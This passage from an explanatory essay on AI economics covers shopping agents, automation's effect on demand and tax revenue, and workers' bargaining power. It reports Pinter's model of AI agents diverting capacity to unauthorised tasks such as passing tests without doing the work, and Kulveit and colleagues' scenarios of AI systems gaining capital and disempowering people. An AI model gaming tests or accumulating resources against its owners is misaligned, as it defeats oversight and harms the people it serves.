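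This evidence reopens the argument between Galbraith and Hayek. If many rival sellers had equally persuasive AI, and buyers listened to several of them, their efforts might largely cancel out, and Hayek's reply would stand. His reply is much weaker if people get most of their advice from one assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about politics: when both sides of a contest use the best AI, power may pass to the companies that supply it, since they decide which positions their models will promote. A company that runs a popular shopping assistant could likewise decide which brands the assistant promotes, and its customers would hear no competing advice.

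AI persuasion could also leave buyers better informed. Some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. A buyer's own agent could check a seller's 37 claims faster than she could read them, but this would help her only if the agent acted in her interest.

### Rules for purchasing agents

One proposal is to require agents to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher position in their recommendations, as the European Union already requires for search results. Allouah and colleagues' results suggest that this would have a limited effect on agents that read such labels. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product to the top row multiplied its odds of being chosen over any given rival by about 3.4, whereas the "Sponsored" label cut them by about 13%, so a seller who paid for the top row would still have a large advantage. Labels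 may not protect human buyers much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive, though a label that reveals a payment might work better.

A stricter proposal would impose a duty of loyalty, like the duty of a lawyer or trustee to put the client's interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies should owe such duties to the people whose data they hold. A duty of loyalty would stop a shopping assistant from recommending a worse kettle because the manufacturer pays a commission. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company funded by advertising can't be loyal both to its users and to shareholders who profit from the advertising. Their objection is strongest for free assistants, because a company that charges its users a subscription and takes nothing from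 sellers would find loyalty much easier.

A loyal agent could still be incompetent. The agents in the simulated market earned no commission, and Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes. Some of these look easy to fix. A developer could program an agent to wait for several offers before accepting one, or show it products in random order and have it choose several times. Other biases will be found only by testing. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards showing how strongly each agent responds to position, price, ratings and endorsements. Given what happened with Gemini, testers would have to repeat the measurements after every update.

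Bansal and colleagues also recommend that people keep the final decision on important purchases. This protects buyers only if they look at the alternatives instead of approving the first option. Buyers can also protect themselves by telling their agents what they care about. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and were less influenced by the platform's endorsements, although some position bias remained.

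## Whether an economy can grow without human buyers

An economy can in principle keep growing while people's own purchases become a small part of it, because companies and governments buy things too. Many people conclude that automation has a natural limit, because laid-off workers buy less, including from other firms, and firms need customers to stay in business. If firms did depend on human customers in this way, owners would have a selfish reason to make sure ordinary people had money to spend.

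### Investment in place of consumption

Economists divide spending on a country's output into four parts:

output = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Investment here means spending on new machines, buildings, software and homes, not shares. Net exports are exports minus imports. In an economy much like America's, each $100 of output might consist of $68 of consumption, $18 of investment, $17 of government purchases and −$3 of net exports. If households lost wages and spent $20 less, while companies spent $20 more on data centres and power stations, output would still be $100.

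The equation doesn't guarantee that companies would want to do this. A café chain that expects fewer customers doesn't order more espresso machines. Investment has usually depended on consumption in this way, but machines that can build other machines would weaken the link. Suppose a company's 100 robots dig ore, smelt it and assemble new robots, increasing their number by 20% a year. After 30 years the company would have about 24,000 robots. Statisticians would count every new robot as investment, and the economy would be growing fast, even if no household had bought anything from the company.

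The robots count towards output at their market price, though, so somebody has to be willing to buy them. If investors buy them only to resell to other investors, the price can collapse as soon as they doubt that anyone will eventually want to keep the robots. This kind of growth still needs final buyers, but they don't have to be ordinary people. A billionaire might want to own more robots than anyone else, a government might want an army of them, and an AI system might buy them to pursue a goal of its own.

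In the United States, investment is growing much faster than consumption but hasn't replaced it. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, consumption at 3.8%, business investment at 12.7% and spending on information processing equipment at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government later revised output growth to 4.3% and consumption growth to 4.2%, according to HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026).

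Wages explain little of that consumption. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that the total wage bill rose by only 0.6% after inflation over the previous year, and attributes much of the extra spending to rich households' gains on shares. The comparison is rough because it sets a year's wages against one quarter's consumption. The spending may also not last, because an AI-led sell-off of shares has since begun.

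### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would go on laying people off even if they could see their customers losing income, because each firm keeps all the savings from its layoffs but bears only part of the lost sales.

In the model, several identical firms sell the same product. Each worker does one task, and each firm decides what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. AI costs less than a worker, but each additional task is harder to integrate than the last. Laid-off workers recover part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fixed proportion of their income on the product, while owners spend nothing on it. The firms all sell at the same price, so they share any fall in spending equally.

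In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, a firm saves $70 by replacing a $100 worker with $30 of AI. The worker recovers $30 of her lost income and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that laid her off loses only $5 of that. It will therefore automate any task where integrating AI costs less than $65, although the seven firms together would earn more if they automated only the tasks where it costs less than $35.

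In general,

fraction of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

fraction that would maximise the firms' total profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

where s is the saving per task, ℓ the industry's lost sales per task, N the number of firms, and k how steeply the integration cost rises. If that cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, the firms automate 65% of tasks instead of 35%. Workers' income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%. The owners lose out as well: automating 35% of tasks would have raised each firm's profit by about $6.10 for every job it started with, while automating 65% raises it by only $1.60.

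Foreseeing the damage doesn't stop firms from causing it, because automating 65% is the best choice for each firm whatever its rivals do. If firms agreed to stop at 35%, each would have a reason to cheat. Competition makes the problem worse, since a firm with more rivals bears less of the damage it causes. A monopolist would bear all of it and stop at 35%.

Better AI also makes the problem worse. If AI also produces more per task than a worker does, a firm that automates more than its rivals can win a larger share of customers' spending. But all the firms do the same, so their shares don't change. Total spending still depends on workers' incomes, and the extra output only lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure counts money, so it misses much of what customers gain from lower prices. They don't claim that better AI would make people worse off overall.

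They favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result. In the example the tax would be $30, and firms would then stop automating at 35%. In their model, a tax on profits or an unconditional payment to everybody would not change the incentive to automate. Revenue from the automation tax could fund retraining, and if retrained workers recovered more of their income, the tax could fall.

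The trap depends on money leaving the industry and not coming back. Every dollar the firms take in goes to their workers, owners or suppliers. If they all spent the same proportion of it on the product, automation wouldn't reduce sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend some of their profits on the product. If the owners in the example spent half, firms would still automate 61% of tasks. But the money paid for AI and its integration still disappears from the model, although in reality it is income for chipmakers, electricians and engineers.

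Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think modelling one industry understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs spend less in every industry. But whoever receives the money instead can also spend it in any industry, so such a model could equally exaggerate the problem.

Owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, so the worry has some basis. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds that the office workers most exposed to AI are disproportionately in the top fifth by income, a group that accounts for much of consumer spending. Demand would therefore fall further if they lost their salaries than if the same number of average earners did. The paper describes itself as a stress test, and it explores what could go wrong without estimating how likely that is.

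Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that the trap would appear as falling profits during mass layoffs, and say that job losses have not been large or fast enough to cause this. In the third quarter of 2026, layoffs were historically low and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, according to HeadTopics, so there is no sign of the trap yet.

### Prices, interest rates and owners' spending

In February 2026, a fictional financial scenario by the research firm Citrini and Alap Shah made the demand objection famous. In the scenario, AI agents have replaced so many office workers by June 2028 that American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen by 38%. Citrini and Shah called the machines' output "Ghost GDP" because it enriched the owners of computing power but never reached consumers. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* points out that Citrini gave no explicit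 model, so readers can't tell what the scenario assumed.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports a reply by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, who argued that the collapse requires labour income to vanish and owners to spend none of their profits. In practice owners consume some, reinvest some and pay some in tax. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, takes the danger more seriously. If a few technology companies made enormous profits and tried to save them, demand could fall across the economy and unemployment rise. He thinks governments could prevent this by taxing the profits and spending the money, and cites the pandemic as evidence that they can act on a large scale.

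Interest rates provide another defence. If people want to save more than companies want to invest, rates tend to fall, which encourages borrowing to build and buy things. The central bank can help by cutting its own rate below the neutral rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains spending. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, explains in American Banker's *Fed's Jefferson wary of inflationary pressure from AI* that the neutral rate reflects the balance of saving and investment. At present the problem is closer to too little saving than too much. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said that strong investment may have pushed the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*. She added that this could reverse once AI's productivity gains arrive.

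Lower interest rates may keep demand up without bringing back jobs. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Cook warned that the central bank might be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. If a café lays off its barista because customers have stopped coming, cheaper credit may bring back both the customers and her job. But if the café replaced her with a cheaper machine, it may respond to more customers by buying another machine instead of rehiring her.

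Falling prices help people who still have some income, but not people who have none. If somebody's income falls by 20% and prices fall by 30%, she can buy about 14% more than before. Debts don't shrink with prices, though. Suppose she earned $5,000 a month and paid $1,500 on her mortgage, which left her $3,500. She now earns $4,000 and has $2,500 left after the mortgage, which at the new prices buys only 2% more than the $3,500 did before.

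Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) relies on Say's law, the principle that producing things generates the income to buy them. It argues that AI companies couldn't earn billions unless prices were low enough for most people to buy a great deal. But the companies could earn those billions from other companies, governments and the rich. The post accepts that readers may dislike how the income is distributed.

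These are good reasons to doubt that automation would cause a permanent slump. They are much weaker reasons to expect that most people would do the buying, and without a slump, firms would have no selfish reason to make sure that people have money to spend.

### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people keep or increase their wealth but make a shrinking share of the economy's decisions. Suppose output grows by 10% a year and human consumption by 2%:

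| Year | Output | Human consumption | Consumption as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 10 | 259 | 85 | 33% |
| 20 | 673 | 104 | 15% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 127 | 7% |

Consumption rises by 81% in 30 years, so people would probably feel that things were going well, but all other spending grows 54-fold. Kulveit and colleagues fear that almost all economic activity could eventually serve AI operations, such as building huge computing infrastructure for calculations that people neither understand nor care about. They would consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell, because people could no longer direct those resources to their own ends.

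A falling consumption share doesn't prove that people have lost influence, however. The American share was far higher in 1932 than it is now, yet few Americans felt powerful during the Depression. A country building many railways may consume a small part of its output for years because its people have chosen to invest. The 7% share is worrying only if people have no control over how the rest of output is used.

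### Outbid for land and energy

In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems outcompeting people for land, energy and raw materials, which makes necessities unaffordable even while total output grows. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year, $20,000 of it on housing, food and energy. If machines' demand for land and power makes these five times as expensive, they will cost the household $100,000. Even if its income rises to $90,000 and everything else becomes free, it will have to eat worse or move somewhere smaller.

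An average figure for consumption could hide this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that entertainment in virtual worlds, for instance, might become very cheap. If statisticians gave enough weight to this entertainment, they could report rising consumption while people couldn't afford to heat their homes.

People could also lose access to goods without anyone directly outbidding them. Companies may stop making a product for people, or maintaining its supply chain, when sales to people no longer cover the fixed costs, as with the small car that too few people could afford.

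The AI boom has already produced mild competition of this kind. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades, according to The National Memo. Businesses in parts of the country couldn't find construction workers, partly because of deportations, and spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025.

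Booms often cause shortages like these, and high prices normally encourage more supply. Restrepo expects AGI itself to help expand the supply of land and energy. For absolute disempowerment to occur, machines' demand would have to outgrow supply for many years while people's incomes failed to keep up. Governments would also have to let this happen, although they could ration energy or reserve land for housing.

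### People own the machines

The most important objection to both scenarios is that capital belongs to people. After 30 years in the example, people might own everything that the other 93% of spending had paid for. They would be much richer than their consumption suggests, and could decide at any time to build more houses and fewer data centres. Redirecting a tenth of that 93% would more than double their consumption. On this view, consumption's share falls only because people are saving a lot.

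The objection is sound as long as owners actually decide what happens to their capital. Humans would then still control the economy, but most of them might have little influence over it. If a few thousand families owned nearly all the machines, a tenant without savings would have no more say than if the machines owned themselves.

Even the families' control could weaken if they had more money than they cared to spend. Somebody with $10 billion and a return of 10% receives $1 billion a year. Even if she spends $20 million of it, the other $980 million goes into more capital. She can still redirect that money whenever she likes, but once she has all she wants, she has little reason to pay attention to how somebody else invests it.

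That somebody may well be an AI system. AI shopping agents already fill in wants that their users haven't stated, and an investment agent could do the same with far more money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to leave their investment decisions to AI as well. An owner who sees only her annual return can't tell whether her money is paying for hospitals or for machines that serve other machines. She could tell her agent to favour human needs, but if that lowered her return, owners who gave no such instruction would gradually own more of the economy.

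Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models what happens when owners delegate resources to AI agents that don't fully share their aims. In the basic version, human-owned firms produce with workers and AI. Each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task, and the owner can't directly control how it divides the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until

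(fraction of income expected to survive) × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = score from diverting one more unit

Market prices limit how much capacity the agents divert. When they all divert capacity, the supply of useful AI work shrinks, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have more reason to do it.

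A shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, and that the loss would reduce firms' income but not the agents' scores. If there is a 10% chance of losing half of all income, firms keep 95% of their income on average. If the chance rises to 40%, they keep 80%. Useful work then becomes less attractive to the agents, while diversion remains as rewarding as before. More diversion can therefore cause still more, and the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

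To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply only one outcome, with relatively little diversion, but their adverse scenarios imply much greater losses. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and AI models' opinions about how far AI agents would stray are weak evidence.

Owners could also pay to check what their agents do. In the model, more checking alone doesn't necessarily make people better off, because when all firms do it, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable again. People could gain if firms together shifted a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

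The model only partly supports the ownership objection. In the basic version, wages restrain the agents, so the restraint would disappear if machines did all the work. In a version with two industries, the prices of goods can also restrain them. Pinter also assumes that people consume everything the firms produce. In a real economy, an agent that cared only about profit would serve whoever paid most, including the owners of other machines. Market discipline might therefore keep agents working for their owners' profit without making them produce what most people want.

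The ownership objection would fail completely for any capital that AI systems held themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider an economy that autonomous AI partly controls. In their equations for a single country, it makes no difference to the inhabitants whether income goes to foreigners or to AI. If AI services earn $100 billion and 40% goes to either, the country's own people share the remaining $60 billion. The difference is large for the world as a whole, because foreign owners are people who may consume the income or pay tax on it at home.

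Suppose AI systems started with only 1% of all capital, earned 10% a year and reinvested all their earnings, while people earned the same return but spent half of theirs. AI systems would own half of all capital after about 99 years. Governments would have plenty of time to notice and could forbid AI systems to own property. But such a law wouldn't affect a company that people owned on paper but that reinvested all its profits on the advice of an AI system its shareholders never questioned.

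## How automation changes what governments can tax

When automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, governments can in principle still tax it. But most take a larger share of wages than of income from machines, so the same income usually brings in less revenue after it moves. How much less depends on what kind of profit it becomes and which country can tax the owner.

### How much revenue comes from work

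In the average OECD country, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of tax revenue in 2023 and taxes on goods and services supplied 31.2%, according to the tax news site Regfollower. Corporate income tax brought in 11.9% and property taxes 5.1%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Social security contributions supplied about a quarter, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*. (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is an American think tank that opposes special taxes on AI.)

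Income tax and social contributions make up about half of all revenue. Some income tax falls on rents and dividends instead of pay, but wages also fund much of the spending that governments tax. Governments' reliance on work has been growing. The average tax take reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, largely because of taxes on labour, and social contributions rose relative to GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with figures, according to the OECD (2025).

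The American federal government depends even more on taxing work. About three quarters of its revenue comes from labour according to Brookings, and 84% according to RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025). Counting all personal income tax as a tax on work gives a share close to RAND's, although people also pay that tax on dividends and capital gains. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expects federal revenue to average 17.7% of GDP over the next decade, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). On these estimates, taxes on work would bring in between 13% and 15% of GDP.

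### Why machines pay less tax

An effective tax rate is the share of income paid in tax after allowances and deductions. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the US rate on labour is 25.5% to 33.5%. They found that the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. More generous depreciation allowances explain about half of that decline.

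The timing of these allowances greatly affects a firm's return. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $1,000 that brings in $1,100 a year later and is then worthless, and the tax on profits is 21%, as in the United States. If the firm deducts the cost when the money comes in, it pays $21 in tax on its $100 profit and keeps $79, a return of 7.9% instead of 10%.

If the company can instead deduct the whole cost as soon as it buys the machine, it saves $210 in tax on its other profits, so the machine costs it $790 after tax. A year later it pays 21% tax on the $1,100 and keeps $869. That is 10% more than $790, the same return it would have earned without the tax.

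The state still gains if the machine earns more than investors need. If the normal return is 10% and the machine brings in $1,300, the state collects $273 after giving up $210 a year earlier. Of that, $231 repays the $210 with a 10% return. The other $42 is 21% of the $200 that the machine brings in beyond what investors need. Economists call that $200 an economic rent because the firm would have bought the machine without it.

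The American tax law of 2025 expanded these immediate deductions. It cut the effective tax rate on new investment by an average of six percentage points for corporations and eight for businesses whose owners pay the tax themselves, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. Keightley and Gravelle (2025), in *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, calculate that the change lowered the cost of using business capital by 2.3%, which they expect to raise investment by only 1.4%.

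*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses CBO estimates of the tax rates under the new law. It also calculates a combined rate of 28% on rents and on profits from assets that firms already own. The company pays 21%, and its shareholders then pay about 9% of what is left. The shareholders' rate is this low because they owe tax on a capital gain only when they sell, and their heirs can escape tax on gains made before they inherit.

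| Income in the United States | Effective tax rate | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 25.5–33.5% | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| Equipment and software, 2010s | 10% | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| Equipment and software, after 2017 | 5% | Acemoglu and colleagues |
| New equipment, after the 2025 law | about 6% | CBO |
| New business buildings, after the 2025 law | about 21% | CBO |
| Rents and existing assets | 28% | Dynan and colleagues |

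The methods differ, so the 5% and 6% figures don't show that the tax on equipment rose, but the larger differences are informative. A data centre's computers are taxed much less heavily than its building if they earn only a normal return. An AI company with large profits above the normal return may pay about the same tax rate on them as its engineers pay on their salaries. Automation therefore threatens tax revenue most when competition is strong and machines earn little more than they cost.

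### What a falling labour share does to revenue

Suppose a government takes 25% of labour income and 10% of capital income, and the labour share falls from 60% of output to 40%. Revenue as a share of output is

before: 0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 10% = 19%

after: 0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 10% = 16%

Output must grow by about 19% (19 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.19) for the government to collect as much as before. At 2% growth a year, that takes nearly nine years. For comparison, population ageing could lower the average OECD country's tax take by one percentage point of GDP by 2060, according to an OECD working paper described by Regfollower (2026).

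The result depends heavily on the 10% tax rate on capital. If the 20 points of output that move to capital are rents, and the government taxes them at 28%, revenue rises slightly, to 19.6% of output. Revenue could also fall by more than three points if much of the new profit goes to foreign companies the government can't tax.

### The most that taxes on work can raise

A government that loses revenue this way could try taxing wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much this could bring in. They assume that

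output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is work and a is the capital share. Labour's share is then 1 − a. If the government takes a fraction t of wages, people work less:

L = L₀ × (1 − t)^e

Here L₀ is how much people would work without the tax, and e is the elasticity of labour supply, which measures how strongly they respond to changes in take-home pay. If e is 0.5, a 1% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 0.5%.

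Less work means less output, though output falls by a smaller percentage because the machines are still there. Output is proportional to (1 − t)^(e(1−a)), so the government's revenue is proportional to

t × (1 − t)^(e(1−a))

Raising t increases revenue as long as the larger slice makes up for the smaller output. The two effects cancel when 1/t = e(1 − a)/(1 − t), which gives

revenue-maximising tax rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e(1 − a))

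Multiplying this rate by labour's share gives the ceiling:

labour-tax revenue as a share of output = (1 − a) ÷ (1 + e(1 − a))

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 10% |

The table uses an elasticity of 0.5. The 46% is higher than the OECD's average tax take of 34.1%, but it is a share of output that the tax itself has reduced. At a rate of 77%, people would work about half as much and output would be 36% lower, so revenue would equal only about 30% of what output would have been without the tax. Korinek and Lockwood also assume that the capital stock stays fixed. If investors built fewer machines because there were fewer people to run them, the government would collect even less.

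Once the labour share falls below about 41%, even the revenue-maximising tax on work can't bring in 34.1% of output. When the capital share is very high, how much people change their work in response to tax hardly matters, because wages are such a small part of income. Doubling the elasticity to 1 lowers the last figure in the table only from 9.5% to 9.1%.

The ceiling on revenue from wage taxes is a share of output, so revenue could still grow in dollars. If the capital share rose from 0.4 to 0.9 while output grew to five times its size, the most the government could raise from wages would be slightly higher than before. Korinek and Lockwood accept this, but expect governments to want other sources of revenue anyway, because economists' usual measures of social welfare take inequality into account. Which taxes could replace those on work depends on whether people still do most of the consuming.

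### What budget projections assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes in its forecast that AI will raise annual productivity growth outside farming and government by only 0.1 percentage points over the coming decade. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* combines CBO's view with estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and finds that AI could make federal debt about $435 billion lower by 2035. The annual deficit would shrink by just 0.3% of GDP.

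Dynan and colleagues examine larger effects over 30 years. Without them, CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175%. In each of their four scenarios AI reduces that debt:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with CBO's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for everybody | 0.5 points | Everybody, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP lower |
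| More inequality | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Permanent job losses | 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

Inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the richest fifth pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. In the fourth scenario, unemployment rises by two percentage points and another 4% of adults leave the workforce. AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the second scenario, but the debt is no lower, because Dynan and colleagues assume that capital owners pay only 15% on their extra income. They get this figure by averaging a 10% rate on normal returns with the 28% rate on other profits, then reducing the result to account for evasion. If the richest fifth earned the extra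 income from both work and capital, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP instead of 49%.

These figures are less reassuring about taxation because most of the improvement comes from spending. In the first scenario, revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Another 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, partly because pensions rise with prices rather than wages after retirement. American governments have kept most other spending roughly steady relative to GDP for decades, and Dynan and colleagues warn that much of the improvement may prove illusory if they continue to do so.

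An analysis in Reason (2026) estimates that helping displaced workers could use up 15% to 40% of the new revenue from AI. At 25%, this help would cost $250 billion a year by 2036, which implies new revenue of about $1 trillion a year before that cost. A universal payment of $3,000 a year would use up all of the new revenue.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues reach much gloomier results for an average OECD country in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, written for the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned about AI's effect on tax revenue. Over ten years, total revenue is about flat in the most favourable of their six scenarios and 15% lower in the least favourable. Including the cost of modest support for displaced workers, the loss reaches 28%. The scenarios are meant to illustrate the risk, not predict it.

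These projections differ from the American ones partly because Ieong and colleagues count profits that leave the country, whereas Dynan and colleagues set aside international flows and give all the extra income to Americans. Ieong and colleagues also count gains that people receive as lower prices or free services, which income tax can't reach. The resulting loss of revenue is easy to exaggerate. If a parent uses a free AI tutor and spends the $50 she saves on dinner, the restaurant still pays sales tax and its waiter still pays income tax.

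RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* points out that if companies sell AI at cost, prices could fall across the economy. Tax receipts would fall with prices but the federal debt would not, so the debt would become harder to repay.

### Could growth make up the loss?

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (ITIF, 2026) argues that the worry about revenue is overblown. Its simple model starts with a labour share of 57%, a 17% tax on labour and federal revenue of $4.7 trillion. Because the economy grows, the labour share would have to fall to 52% within a year to push revenue below $4.7 trillion. It would then have to keep falling, to 21% by the tenth year, for revenue to stay below that level. ITIF considers this close to implausible because workers have always moved into new jobs before.

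The model overstates how well growth protects tax revenue. Its revenue grows by a little over 4% a year at a constant labour share, which must include inflation, and inflation also raises government costs. If output grew by 2% a year in real terms, real revenue would fall below its starting level with a labour share of 39% in the tenth year. ITIF's figures also imply that work supplies only 57% of federal revenue. If it supplies three quarters, the labour-share threshold is about 43%.

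ITIF also makes an assumption that works in the opposite direction, treating income that leaves labour as untaxed. If capital owners paid 10% tax on it, the labour share would have to fall to about 32% in ten years before revenue fell, which is still far faster than any fall on record. Growth can therefore protect revenue against a moderate shift from wages to profits. But past experience is weak evidence about AI that could also do the new jobs. And if revenue stayed level for ten years while output grew by 22%, it would fall from 17% of GDP to 14%.

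Taxes on capital could also raise more than these models suggest. The Tax Foundation argues in Fortune (2026) that existing taxes on capital gains, profits and property might bring in more than governments expect, with some of the property tax coming from data centres. Capital gains taxes can raise revenue before AI displaces any workers, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. Investors who sell then pay tax on gains that reflect profits the company may not earn for years. If investors lower their expectations, share prices and tax receipts fall, so a government that relied on these receipts for pensions would need large reserves.

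### Countries that buy AI from abroad

ITIF says that lost taxes on labour would matter little if domestic companies and consumers kept most of the productivity gains. Many countries can't count on that, because they buy AI from foreign companies. Under the usual international rules, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a taxable presence there, such as an office. Selling software over the internet may not create one.

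An insurer in a country with no large AI companies might employ a clerk at a total cost of $50,000 a year. Income tax and social contributions take an average of 34.9% of labour costs in the OECD, according to the Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, so the state would receive about $17,450. If the insurer replaces her with a foreign AI service that costs $20,000, its profit rises by $30,000, and at a tax rate of 20% the state collects $6,000. The state loses about two thirds of the revenue even though the domestic firm keeps most of the gain.

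If the AI company has few competitors, it might charge $45,000 instead. The insurer would still switch, but its profit would rise by only $5,000 and the state would collect $1,000. If the clerk found another job at the same pay, the state would collect more tax than before at either price. Re-employment and the price of AI therefore affect tax revenue more than whether the insurer is a domestic company.

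Poorer countries tend to rely less on personal income tax. In Latin America and the Caribbean, it supplied only 9.6% of revenue in 2024, while taxes on goods and services supplied 49.2%, according to Regfollower. African countries also rely heavily on taxes on goods and company profits, according to The Accountant. If wages fell, these countries would lose less income tax than richer ones, but they would still lose sales tax as people who lost wages spent less. Corporate tax supplies 17.4% of revenue in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 11.9% in the OECD, so the region would be hurt more if local firms' profits moved to foreign AI suppliers.

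A country can still gain from importing AI, because cheaper services raise its people's real incomes. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026), which models trade across many countries and industries, projects that AI's productivity gains over the next decade will vary widely between countries. A country with small gains would have little growth to make up for lost taxes on work. If the insurer's supplier is American, the United States can tax the supplier's profit, while the clerk's government has to pay her unemployment benefit.

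## Why employers and governments respond to the people they depend on

If a government replaced all its lost wage tax with money from another source, it could pay its bills as before, but it would no longer need its citizens to earn anything. Citizens would lose leverage as well as income. People whom others depend on can refuse to cooperate. Workers can strike or quit, taxpayers can hide their income, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. The possibility that they will refuse is often enough to get them better treatment.

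### What a strike costs

Suppose a factory takes in $1 million a day after paying for materials, and $400,000 of that goes to its workers. If they all strike, the owner loses $1 million in takings and saves $400,000 in wages, so the strike costs him $600,000 a day. If robots can keep half of production going, he loses $500,000 in takings and saves the same wages, so the strike costs him only $100,000 a day. He still wants the workers back, because they add more than they cost, but they now give up the same pay to cost him a sixth as much. Workers can therefore lose their leverage well before automation replaces them.

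In January 1986, more than 5,000 British print workers went on strike against Rupert Murdoch's newspapers. Murdoch had secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists could typeset their own articles on computers and a much smaller workforce could run the presses. He no longer needed the strikers to publish, so he dismissed them and kept the newspapers running. They gave up after about a year.

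An employer's need for labour gives workers leverage only if they are free to withhold it. Slave owners in the American South needed labour badly and used force to get it. The Black Death made workers scarce across much of Europe, and English wages rose even though Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually dealt with scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Workers also need to be hard to replace individually. Migrants do most of the work in the Gulf states, but an employer there can usually send one home and hire another.

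### Hyundai's robots

A 2026 dispute at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor shows what workers can win while the company still needs them. Hyundai Motor's parent group had announced plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on production lines. The union, which also wanted a larger share of profits, said it would "reject the deployment of robots on production lines without an agreement with workers", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal*.

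The union went on strike for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The factories run two shifts, so the production lines stopped for 120 hours. Industry estimates put the loss at 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales, though *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts it at just over 1 trillion won.

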